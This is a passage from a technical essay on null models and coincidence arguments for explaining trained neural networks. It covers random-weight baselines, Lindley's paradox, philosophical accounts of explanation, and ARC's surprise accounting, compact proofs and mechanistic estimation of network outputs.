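For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. Méloux and colleagues warn that this does not mean the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. The comparison measures how much information the trained layers add.

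They also repeated part of a well-known experiment on whether language models contain a map of the world. A probe predicted a place's latitude and longitude from Pythia's internal numbers for its name. This time, the random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers.

The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After all the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be noise. Training did produce geographical structure, but much of it was already in the embeddings, before the first layer. Someone who compared the trained model with guessing would have attributed all of it to the network as a whole.

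Méloux and colleagues respond to people who blame these failures on particular methods and expect better methods to fix them. They argue that many of the proposed fixes, such as limiting what a probe can learn by itself, are statistical controls under another name. They have some sympathy for the view that an explanation is good if it proves useful, but point out that a test of usefulness can also produce a spurious result if nobody checks how a random network would do on it.

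### Which null model answers which question

When a random ReLU network gives a thousand identical answers, it does so because ReLU's outputs are never negative. Similarly, latents track single tokens because each token has a fixed embedding. These causes are part of the null model, so the properties they produce are unsurprising under it. Choosing a null model therefore means choosing which causes to take for granted.

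For a trained network, there are several useful choices:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | The architecture | Would an untrained network have the property? |
| Random weights with the trained mean and variance | The architecture and the overall scale of the weights | Is the scale of the weights enough? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | What the network has learned about individual tokens | Do the later layers contribute anything? |
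| Shuffled weights | Every trained value, but not its position | Does the arrangement of the weights matter? |
| Training on random labels | The architecture, inputs and training method | Does the property depend on a real link between inputs and labels? |
| Retraining from a new random start | Everything except the starting weights | Does this kind of training usually produce the property? |

The answers can differ for a single network. Suppose a trained network gives a thousand identical outputs because its output bias is too large. Suppose also that networks with fresh random weights, small biases and a zero-mean activation function almost never do this. The property is then rare among those random networks, and the large bias is structure that training introduced.

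Another null model shuffles the weights within each layer, and the biases too. If the network has only one output, shuffling leaves its output bias unchanged, and the shuffled network will usually still give a thousand identical answers. The property is therefore common under this null model. This is consistent with the earlier result, but it narrows down the cause, because the arrangement of the other weights evidently doesn't matter.

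A large enough network can memorise random labels for 1,000 yes-or-no training questions. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show that the network has found a rule, even though the score carries about 1,000 bits of surprise under the coin-toss model. Accuracy on new questions is better evidence, because a network trained on random labels would do no better than chance on them.

Some null models cannot test certain claims. One option Méloux and colleagues list is to treat a layer's lists of numbers as points in space and rotate them randomly. This mixes the numbers within each list but keeps all the distances between points, so a linear probe can do just as well afterwards. Rotation would therefore be a useless control for the experiments with BERT, but a good one for the claim that individual neurons have special meanings, because it scrambles the neurons.

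A null model can also be too strict. Retraining from a new random start keeps so much the same that almost everything the network reliably learns becomes unsurprising. If a hundred retrained networks all play good chess, then good chess is not rare under this null model, even though each network must contain something that lets it play well.

### Where a property came from and how it works

Training favours weights that give low error, so low error in a trained network is unsurprising. People often explain a network's other striking properties in the same way, by saying that it was trained to have them. This is usually true, but it doesn't show which features of the weights are responsible.

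Luck in the search can explain very little. Trying a million random settings of the weights could be expected to turn up a property with about 20 bits of surprise. Training gets much further because it repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and these adjustments build up. The final weights must therefore contain something that produces the low error, whether a general rule, a large store of memorised answers or a mixture.

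Méloux and colleagues give a tiny example in which a network's behaviour does not reveal its mechanism. The network receives a single bit, X, and copies it to two internal components, A and B. It outputs 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X.

Suppose we try to find the mechanism by setting components to 0. Either A or B alone still produces the right output when the other is set to 0. So three explanations reproduce the behaviour perfectly: the network uses A, it uses B, or it uses both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable.

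To separate these explanations, we need to interfere with one component and leave the other running. If X is 1 and we force A to 0, the output is still 1, which rules out the explanation that the network uses only A. Forcing B to 0 instead rules out the explanation that it uses only B. Only the explanation that includes both components predicts the results of all such interventions.

Suppose training rewarded the network only for making its output equal to X. It could have produced a network that uses A alone, B alone, or both. All three would have been trained to output X, and all three would have zero error. But they would behave differently if A failed, and we couldn't predict from the training objective how the trained network would behave.

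The Alignment Research Center wants to find the mechanism behind a trained network's low error, even if no human could understand that mechanism. It hopes to do this by recording structure as training adds it. Under its June 2026 plan, an algorithm would use that structure as advice when estimating how the network behaves. The algorithm might, for example, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure so rare that no test had triggered it.

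This approach starts from networks with random weights, where a good null model can make accurate predictions. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of such a network on Gaussian inputs without running the network. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than averaging the network's outputs over sampled inputs. Hilton compares the random-weight case to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder.

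## A network that says yes slightly too often: the difference from significance testing

A well-chosen null model gives a probability, which can be used in more than one way. In a significance test, the tester fixes a threshold in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the null model if the p-value falls below it. The no-coincidence principle works differently, although it can look like the same procedure with a far stricter threshold. An invented example helps to show the difference.

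Suppose a network outputs yes or no for each 20-bit input. Someone picks 100,000 inputs at random, allowing repeats, and the network outputs yes for 50,500 of them. The null model is that it outputs yes half the time.

Under this null model, the average count is 50,000, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × ½ × ½), or about 158. The excess of 500 is therefore 3.16 standard deviations. A result at least that far from the average, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.0016, or more than 9 bits of surprise, so the tester rejects the null model.

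A likelihood ratio also needs an alternative, and the wide random networks of the last section supply one. When the numbers behind any two answers had a correlation of 0.5, half of each number's variance came from a part common to all inputs. That common part sets the network's overall rate of yes answers, and across random networks the rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Every count from 0 to 100,000 is then equally likely, so

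probability of exactly 50,500 if all rates are equally likely = 1/100,001 ≈ 1.0 × 10^-5.

If the rate is one half, the bell curve gives

probability of exactly 50,500 ≈ e^(−3.16²/2) / (158 × √(2π)) ≈ 1.7 × 10^-5.

The data favour one half by 1.7 to 1, although the p-value was small enough to reject it.

### Lindley's paradox

Dennis Lindley drew attention to this kind of conflict in 1957, and Harold Jeffreys had described it in 1939. It gets worse as the sample grows. Each result below is 3.16 standard deviations above the average:

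| Yes answers | Inputs | p-value | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 1,000 | 0.0017 | 5.9 to 1 against one half |
| 50,500 | 100,000 | 0.0016 | 1.7 to 1 for one half |
| 5,005,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.0016 | 17 to 1 for one half |
| 500,050,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.0016 | 170 to 1 for one half |

According to *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013), the ratio in favour of the null model also grows without limit at a fixed p-value for almost any way of spreading the alternative over the possible values.

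The single rate that fits the data best, 50.5%, makes 50,500 yeses about e^5, or 148, times as probable as a rate of one half does. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that this best-case ratio agrees with the p-value and does not depend on the sample size.

But nobody predicted 50.5%. The alternative covered every rate from 0 to 100%, and most of those rates make 50,500 yeses practically impossible. The rates that fit are equivalent to a band 0.4 percentage points wide, or 0.004 of the range. Averaging over the whole range multiplies 148 by 0.004, which gives about 0.59, or 1/1.7. Statisticians often call the 0.004 an Ockham factor, because it penalises a hypothesis that could have fitted almost any result. A hundred times as much data makes the band ten times narrower, so the penalty is ten times larger.

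The result depends heavily on the alternative. If we spread the alternative evenly between 49% and 51% instead, the band takes up a fifth of the range, and the same data favour the alternative by 29 to 1. For a quantity with no upper limit, we could try spreading the alternative evenly over an infinite range, but then the comparison would favour the null model whatever the data. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* treats the paradox partly as a warning about using such distributions in tests.

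Some papers have tried to remove the conflict. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs alternatives that are completely indifferent to the sample size, so the likelihood ratio no longer depends on it. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) objects to holding the p-value fixed. If the true rate is 50.5%, a sample of ten million should contain about 50,000 extra yeses, not 5,000. That excess is 32 standard deviations, large enough that both the significance test and the likelihood ratio would decisively reject a rate of one half.

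This is a fair description of one growing sample, but the rows of the table are separate results that different people might obtain. Someone who has only the third row still has to decide what it means.

### A switch that does nothing

A second invented network takes two decimal digits and an on-off switch as input. Someone runs it on all 200 possible inputs. For each of the 100 pairs of digits, the answer is the same with the switch on as with it off. If the answers were independent coin tosses, the probability of this would be 2^-100.

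In the first example, the p-value reflected uncertainty about untried inputs, since another 100,000 inputs might have given a different count. The second network has no untried inputs, so we know that the switch never matters. The 2^-100 describes how the network compares with others it might have been.

We could also run the first network on all 1,048,576 inputs. Suppose it says yes to 529,531 of them, which is again 50.5%. We would then know the rate exactly, with no sampling error. Whether the rate is surprising now depends only on the null model. For a function chosen by tossing a coin for every input, a rate of 50.5% is more than 10 standard deviations from the average and carries about 79 bits of surprise, but for a random network whose rate could have been anything, it is unremarkable.

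The thresholds also come from different places. The 0.05 of a significance test is a convention that limits how often testers reject a true null model. Particle physicists use a stricter convention of five standard deviations, or about one chance in 3.5 million, before they announce a discovery. In a coincidence argument, the threshold comes from counting how many objects or properties were in play. For 48-wire reversible circuits, P had to carry more than 92,700 bits of surprise, because that is how many bits it takes to pick out one circuit. If someone found the network with the useless switch by looking through a million networks, the search accounts for 20 of its 100 bits. (Statisticians who run many tests at once tighten their thresholds for the same reason.)

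Finally, a significance test ends when the tester rejects the null model. We learn little from rejecting it for a trained network, because nobody thought the network's answers were coin tosses. According to the coincidence argument, there is also an explanation to find. The switch might have no connection to the rest of the network, its effect might always be too weak to change the answer, or two paths through the network might cancel each other out.

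Baras distinguishes four things people can mean when they say that a fact calls for explanation:

- they are curious about it
- they do not have an explanation
- they have reason to think that an explanation exists
- they have reason to give up some belief that would make the fact a coincidence.

The calculator-keypad numbers clearly call for explanation in the first three senses. The fourth is doubtful, because learning that 37 divides all sixteen numbers doesn't contradict anything we believed about arithmetic. The useless switch also gives us reason to expect an explanation, even though we never believed coin tosses were responsible. This answers the worry that a tiny probability adds nothing when we already know the null model is false.

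### From surprise to odds

To find out how strongly a property points to structure, we can combine the likelihood ratio with the odds we would have given beforehand:

posterior odds of structure = prior odds of structure × (probability of the property given structure) / (probability of the property under the null model)

Suppose the prior odds against some kind of structure are a million to one, and that this kind of structure would produce the property in only one case in a thousand.

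If the null model gives the property a probability of 10^-3, the posterior odds are

10^-6 × 10^-3 / 10^-3 = 10^-6.

They have not moved at all, although a result with a p-value of 0.001 would pass most significance tests. If the null model gives a probability of 2^-100, the posterior odds are

10^-6 × 10^-3 / 2^-100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^21.

The property starts with 100 bits of surprise. The low prior odds subtract 20 and the one-in-a-thousand probability subtracts another 10, which leaves 70. The break-even point is 30 bits, or a null probability of 10^-9.

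The two numbers we supplied were guesses. The conclusion depends heavily on them when the p-value is ordinary, but barely at all when the property is astronomically rare. Even if the prior odds were a billion times lower, at 10^-15, the posterior odds would still be about 10^12 to 1. Coincidence arguments are safest for extremely rare properties because people who disagree about the prior odds will usually still reach the same conclusion.

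The denominator is more doubtful, because the 2^-100 assumes coin tosses. An untrained network might also ignore its switch because the connections from the switch happened to be weak. Weak connections are still structure, so the odds correctly favour structure over coin tosses, but they do not show that training produced that structure.

### Can a small probability refute anything?

The statistician R. A. Fisher, who developed significance testing, described its logic as saying that either something exceptionally rare has happened or the theory is false. Sober accepts that one of these must be true, but his example of the two urns showed that this need not count against the theory.

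Suppose a theory predicts that a roulette wheel will land on double zero once in 38 spins on average, and 3,800 spins produce exactly 100 double zeros. The count matches the prediction exactly, yet the theory gives that particular sequence of double zeros and other results a probability of about 10^-201. Any theory that makes good but uncertain predictions about many independent events will give their combined outcome a tiny probability.

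Sober also criticises a threshold like the one in coincidence arguments. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed rejecting any theory that gives life on Earth a probability below one in 100 billion billion, because there could be at most roughly 100 billion billion suitable planets. Sober replies that suitable planets may differ, and that Dawkins has no grounds to assume Earth's chances were at least average. The Alignment Research Center's count of circuits avoids this objection because its null model gives every circuit the same probability of having P.

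Sober's more general demand that we say what the alternative predicts still applies. His main target is the intelligent design movement, whose advocates argue that evolution makes certain complex organs improbable but do not say how probable a designer would make them. The claim that a network "must have some structure" has the same gap. To fill it, we would have to specify kinds of structure and estimate how often they produce the property. In the calculation above, that estimate was 10^-3.

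The philosopher Paul Horwich included the alternative in his 1982 definition of surprise. He held that an outcome is surprising only if it substantially lowers the probability of the assumptions that made it look improbable. He added that this happens when some initially implausible alternative would make the outcome highly probable. *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* treats these two conditions as separate accounts and rejects both.

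The objection to the first view is that it gets the order wrong. Ten fives in a row make us doubt that a die is fair because they seem to need an explanation. If they needed one only because we already doubted the die, that need could not be our reason for doubting it.

It is hard to say which alternatives the second account should allow. If a magician who likes alternating numbers controlled a die, that would explain why it landed 3535353535. But a magician with a fondness for 1642346124 would explain that sequence equally well, and nobody thinks it needs explaining. One remedy is to allow only alternatives whose prior probability is not negligible. This gives the right answers, but ordinary probability theory then gives them without the idea of surprise.

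The remedy's thresholds must also be compatible with each other. Suppose we require that an outcome has an overall probability below 0.001, that the alternative has a prior above 0.01, and that the outcome has a probability above 0.2 if the alternative is true. No outcome can meet all three conditions, because the alternative alone would contribute more than 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the outcome's probability.

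Another remedy, allowing only alternatives that readily come to mind, is not enough, because someone might happen to think of a demon that loves the sequence 613251436253. That hypothesis has a prior probability of 10^-100, so it should not persuade anyone that the sequence has an explanation.

Description length is a less arbitrary restriction, and it applies to the magician in the same way as to the machine built to produce one particular jumble of coin tosses. Specifying 1642346124 takes 26 bits, which equals its entire surprise, while describing an alternating 3 and 5 takes less than half as many.

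### Do any facts call for explanation?

Some philosophers think that certain facts are striking, and that this by itself is a reason to doubt any theory that implies they have no explanation. They have used this idea to argue for God, for many universes, and against the existence of mathematical objects. Baras (2019), in *A strike against a striking principle*, argues that the everyday examples used to motivate the idea do not support it, because ordinary probability theory accounts for them all.

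Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses. We should then think that the coin is probably not an ordinary one if

P(ordinary) / P(not ordinary) < P(sequence | not ordinary) / P(sequence | ordinary).

The denominator of the right-hand fraction is 2^-100. Even if we were a million to one sure that the coin was ordinary, a hidden mechanism or trick would become the more likely explanation if it produced this exact sequence with a probability above 8 × 10^-25. We don't need to know what the mechanism is. Natural constraints often produce simple patterns, and people who manipulate things tend to produce results that mean something to them, so an alternating sequence easily passes this test, while a typical jumble does not.

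Baras adds that disorder can need explaining too. If a stone thrown in the air darted about at random instead of following a curve, we would want to know why. The stone would be striking because of our experience with other stones, so whether a fact is striking cannot depend on that fact alone. In *Introducing an idea*, the first chapter of a book on the subject, Baras says the book will end with advice to everyone to forget the idea that some facts call for explanation.

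If Baras is right, the posterior odds already contain everything sound in the argument from a rare property to structure. They can show that a reason is overwhelmingly likely in a particular case, but Gowers's principle is the stronger claim that *every* outrageous coincidence has one. No calculation about a single network or circuit could establish that.

### When a coincidence becomes evidence

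Psychologists have found that people's reactions to coincidences partly follow the same calculation. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the theory we favour, but not necessarily by enough to make us accept the alternative. The strongest coincidences therefore combine a high likelihood ratio with very low prior odds.

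This would explain why coincidences lead to both discoveries and superstitions. In 1854, the physician John Snow noticed that cholera deaths in London clustered around a water pump on Broad Street, which strengthened his case that infected water spread the disease. In the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. R. D. Clarke later divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and counted the 537 bombs that fell there. The counts were what one would expect if the bombs had fallen at random.

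A low probability is not enough to make something a coincidence. *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) compares four heads in four tosses (probability 6.25%) with 15 heads and 8 tails in 23 tosses (5.84%). The second is less likely, but only the first seems remarkable. If the alternative to a fair coin is one whose bias could be anything, as in the yes-or-no example, four heads favour the biased coin by 3.2 to 1, while 15 heads and 8 tails slightly favour the fair one.

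Griffiths tested the role of prior odds in an experiment with 101 Stanford undergraduates. All saw the same eight results, each from 100 trials, but they were given one of two stories about them. In one, self-described psychics tried to influence a coin, and the results were numbers of heads. In the other, drugs were supposed to affect the sex of unborn rats, and the results were numbers of males. Some students rated how likely it was that the psychic or drug had an effect, while others chose between "just a coincidence" and "compelling evidence".

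The students needed more extreme results to believe in psychic powers than in the drugs. For example, they responded to 63 heads much as they did to 59 male rats. The higher the average rating one group gave a result, the fewer students in the other group called it a coincidence, with a correlation of −0.98.

Griffiths then worked out which prior probabilities best explained each student's choices. The median was 0.04% for psychic powers and 23% for a drug effect. A result of 63 out of 100 favours an effect by about 3.7 to 1. This raises the probability of a drug effect from 23% to 52%, but that of psychic powers only from 0.04% to 0.15%.

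The model fits well partly because its priors were chosen to match the students' answers. The size of the students' reactions is also hard to explain with the formula. They treated 87 heads about the same as 63 male rats, although 87 out of 100 favours an effect by nearly two trillion to one. Under the formula, any student who still called 87 heads a coincidence must have given psychic powers a prior probability below one in a trillion. Griffiths acknowledges that the students' more extreme judgments were more cautious than the model's.

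On 11 September 2002, a year after the attack on the World Trade Center, a three-digit New York lottery drew 9-1-1. The chance was one in a thousand, and the lottery authorities were suspicious enough to investigate. But if the odds against a hidden cause were a million to one before the draw, they would still be a thousand to one after it, even if that cause made 9-1-1 certain.

### The verifier as a test

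ARC's verifier for reversible circuits has the form of a significance test. The null model is a random circuit, and the test is positive if any advice string makes the verifier accept. It gives a false alarm for at most 1% of random circuits and is positive for every circuit with property P.

Some of the verifier's checks, such as counting the types of gate, could be ordinary significance tests. ARC gives a simpler example: a long random string of bits will almost certainly contain between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros. For a string of two million bits, this holds more than 99% of the time.

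However, the verifier's guarantees are stronger than those of most tests. Trying many explanations and reporting only the best one usually produces false alarms far more often than the nominal rate suggests. Here the 1% already allows for every possible advice string, because no advice string works for the other 99% of random circuits. The verifier must also accept every circuit with P, including any designed to fool it, whereas statisticians usually describe how often a test detects an effect on average.

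But acceptance is poor evidence that a random circuit has P. With 48 wires, at most about one in 65,000 well-mixed random circuits has P. If the verifier accepts 1% of random circuits, at most about 0.15% of those have P. The rest are false alarms, or circuits that are unusual in some other way.

The verifier is more useful when we already know that a circuit has P. Some advice string must then make the verifier accept the circuit, and at least 99% of random circuits have no such string. That string is a candidate explanation for why the circuit has P.

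## A circuit that always answers true: measuring how much an explanation explains

A string that makes ARC's verifier accept a circuit is only a candidate explanation, and some candidates account for more than others. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by Hilton, proposes a way to compare them in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour, given the explanation

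The first term adds up the coincidences that the explanation relies on. The second measures how improbable the behaviour still is given those coincidences. An explanation reveals structure if it lowers the total, but not if it only moves bits from the second term to the first.

### From 256 bits to 23

The post's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which receive the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more gates combine the results, and a seventh gate combines their outputs. One last gate joins the two halves. Some of the wires between gates have NOT gates on them, apparently at random. Yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

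With no explanation, each output might as well be a coin toss. The explanation costs nothing and the behaviour carries 256 bits.

The explanation starts with the last gate, which is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits, to explain. The total is 107.25 bits.

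Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that bring in the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Specifying these 15 relationships takes 15 bits.

The two halves therefore start from opposite values. If we know nothing about the AND and OR gates that follow, each layer halves the correlation between the two halves, from −1 to −1/2, −1/4 and finally −1/8. The last gate's inputs are slightly more likely to disagree than independent inputs would be, so it outputs TRUE with probability 78.125% instead of 75%. That leaves 91.17 bits in the behaviour, for a total of 107.17, so the 15 bits we added to the explanation removed 15.08 bits from the behaviour.

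Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds another 7 bits to the explanation, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, and the last gate is an OR, so the circuit always outputs TRUE and no surprise is left in its behaviour.

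| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT gates seemed almost useless as an explanation until the last step, which depended on them. This could be a problem for ARC, which hopes to find explanations automatically by adjusting them gradually to lower the total. Such a search can easily miss a pattern that helps only in combination with another.

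To decide when to stop looking, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. Hilton had made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR gate. Only one in 2^23 circuits of this shape could have been made this way, so the selection amounts to 23 bits, which equals the surprise. The same reasoning gave 20 bits for a search through a million networks.

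The total can go slightly lower, however, because Hilton's recipe was stricter than necessary. For example, "(x or y) or (not x or not y)" is always TRUE, although both halves use an OR. Of the four combinations for each pair of gates, three keep the output TRUE and one can make it FALSE. (The NOT gates further along determine which one.) Stating that all seven pairs avoid the bad combination takes 7 × log₂(4/3), or 2.9 bits, instead of 7, and still leaves no surprise in the behaviour, so the total falls to 18.9 bits. It is sensible to stop when the total matches the amount of selection, but a match doesn't prove that no other explanation has a lower total.

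### What the bits depend on

We count 1 bit for the last gate because we assume that AND and OR gates are equally common. If nine gates in ten were ORs, noticing that this one is an OR would take only 0.15 bits. If the eight inputs could have entered the bottom half in any order, we would need up to 15 more bits to notice that they enter in the same order as in the top half.

"Reference class" is ARC's term for the collection of circuits that might have occurred, and choosing one raises the same difficulty as choosing a null model. Hilton's example uses a single reference class, but ARC also wants to allow explanations that use other classes, or several at once. ARC concedes that much of the accounting is still ambiguous or informal.

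Even the initial 256 bits depend on treating the outputs as coin tosses. Specifying a circuit of this shape takes only 45 yes-or-no choices, 15 for the gates and 30 for the possible NOTs. If we pick one at random, nothing it does can carry more than 45 bits of surprise. The fall from 256 to 23 therefore measures progress from a starting point that deliberately leaves out the circuit's structure, and doesn't estimate how rare such circuits are.

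Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, an established method for choosing the model that allows the shortest combined description of the model and the data. But surprise accounting keeps the circuit fixed and varies only the explanation. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit summarizes the data well, but it doesn't explain why the original, more complicated circuit always outputs TRUE.

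In practice, we can rarely check every input, so we may not know which behaviour to explain. ARC suggests starting from a claim that random tests support, such as "the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time". The 23-bit explanation would probably still be better than the alternatives, and it would then show that the circuit outputs TRUE for the remaining inputs too.

### What a proof costs

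The last explanation of the Boolean circuit is also a proof that it always outputs TRUE. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations of trained networks into proofs as well. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

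A transformer's attention step sets how much each token contributes to the answer. In these networks, attention grew rapidly with the size of the number, so 41 received about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. The networks then copied the token that received the most attention, which was usually the largest number.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proofs that put a lower limit on a network's accuracy. The simplest runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million of them, and needs no understanding at all. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only sequences with at most three different values, and assumes the worst about everything it has not checked. Cheaper proofs rely on more of the explanation:

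| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | about 2^47 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | about 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | about 2^21 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than checking everything, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The next proof reduces computation by only another factor of 16, and its guarantee is a further 25 points lower. Another low-computation proof guaranteed an accuracy of just 0.0003%.

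*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for grading explanations, because a more accurate explanation gives a better guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. The guarantees fall so quickly because of small irregularities in the weights. For example, a number's position in the sequence slightly affects attention. When Gross and colleagues removed this effect, accuracy barely changed. But a proof has to allow for many such irregularities combining in the most damaging way, and this allowance grows with every component.

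ARC considers this a fatal problem for proofs about large networks, because proving that no pattern exists is often much harder than believing it, as with the digits of π. It prefers heuristic arguments, in which one assumes that irregularities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a similar network that finds the largest of ten numbers. Wu calculated from the weights how much attention the largest number would receive, and from that how strongly the network would favour each answer. The calculation represents each uncertain quantity by ten typical values and treats many of these quantities as independent. Wu predicted that the network would assign the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the measured average was 0.99990.

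That may have been an easy test, since the network was almost perfect. A harder test used 100 versions of the network with random noise added to every weight, which made them less accurate by differing amounts. The estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, still much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs that took little compute.

Wu did not add up the argument's bits of surprise, but strongly suspected that they would exceed the amount of selection that training could have applied. Wu takes that amount to be roughly the number of parameters, about 8,500 here. So a calculation can predict a network's accuracy very well and still rely on too many coincidences to count as a full explanation.

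### Competing with random samples

More recently, ARC has focused on an easier test, which measures how accurately an explanation predicts a network's average output for a given amount of computation. The obvious alternative to using an explanation is to run the network on N random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error of that average is V/N, where V is the variance of the output.

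ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from late 2025, states the "matching sampling principle". For every type of network, there should be an algorithm that estimates the average output from the weights and a short explanation. The algorithm may take about as long as N runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most V/N. The explanation can be longer than the weights by at most a constant factor.

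As it stands, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, c and x. The algorithm has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and there are usually far too many values of c for the explanation to list all the answers.

The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never extrapolate from the inputs it has examined to the ones it hasn't. Suppose a first look at a network's weights suggests that its average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. With 2^20 possible inputs, a mechanistic algorithm would put it at 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because its analysis has revealed no reason for the other outputs to differ from 0.

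Ignoring the pattern in the test results seems perverse, and it gives a terrible estimate if the network always outputs 1. ARC defends it with the no-coincidence principle, which says that a network that always outputs 1 must do so for a reason. Someone can then supply that reason as the explanation. A mechanistic algorithm can ignore such patterns and still estimate well only if each one has an explanation short enough to give to the algorithm.

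ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 for 49% of its inputs, although a rough calculation predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the 2^100 outputs were independent coin tosses, a gap of one percentage point would be practically impossible. The gap may arise because different gates reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. If the explanation includes this correlation, the algorithm can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

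Alternatively, only the first ten bits might affect the output. There are then only 1,024 different cases, and the standard deviation of the average is about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of one point needs no explanation beyond which bits matter. Once the algorithm knows which bits those are, it can check as many of the 1,024 cases as it has time for and assume 50% for the rest. The unused input bits play the same role as the idle wires in the reversible circuits.

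The principle requires only that an estimate match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour may have no pattern to exploit. The ARC conjecture that an OpenAI model refuted required an estimate strictly better than sampling. For trained networks, though, ARC expects a good explanation to do far better.

### Estimates for random networks

The principle is easiest to test when the weights are random, because they have no structure to explain. By the end of 2025, ARC had mechanistic algorithms that matched sampling for several random problems, including permanents of tables whose entries are randomly 1 or −1.

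*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents the method for neural networks that Hilton summarised. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plain layered kind of network that Dunbar and Aaronson studied. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues fix one network's weights and vary its inputs, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson fixed the inputs and varied the weights.

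The first layer shows how this can work without running the network. If the inputs follow independent standard bell curves, a neuron's weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation

s = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

After ReLU, its average is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The weights therefore give the average of every neuron in the first layer exactly.

Later layers are harder because each neuron adds up many ReLU outputs that depend on the same inputs. The method describes these outputs with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm updates the cumulants layer by layer, up to a maximum order K, and uses the average at the last layer as its estimate. In a network of width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

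Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and small enough target errors, their best algorithm matches the accuracy of sampling in about 1/n of the time. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the algorithm was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to fourth order.

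The method does especially well on rare events. In one experiment, the task was to estimate how often an output exceeds 3, using about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. If the true probability is one in 570,000, the event will almost always be absent from that many runs, so sampling gives an estimate of zero. At that probability, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true value.

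These estimates also give the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a new null model for trained networks. Suppose the method is usually off by about 0.01 for random networks of a certain size, but a trained network's average output differs from its estimate by 0.5. That is 50 standard deviations, and according to ARC, a miss of many standard deviations must have a structural reason. If we account for some structure and the corrected estimate agrees with the network, we have probably found that reason. This agreement plays the same role as a fall in total surprise.

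A large estimation error is weak evidence of structure if the method is already unreliable for random networks of that depth. A small error does not show that a network lacks structure, because training might have changed many things about the network without affecting the average we estimated.

The method can also fail on trained networks. It is accurate for random weights because high-order cumulants are then small, but training can make particular ones large. Hilton suspects that the algorithm could be given some form of advice about which ones to track. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates lose accuracy as the weights become less random.

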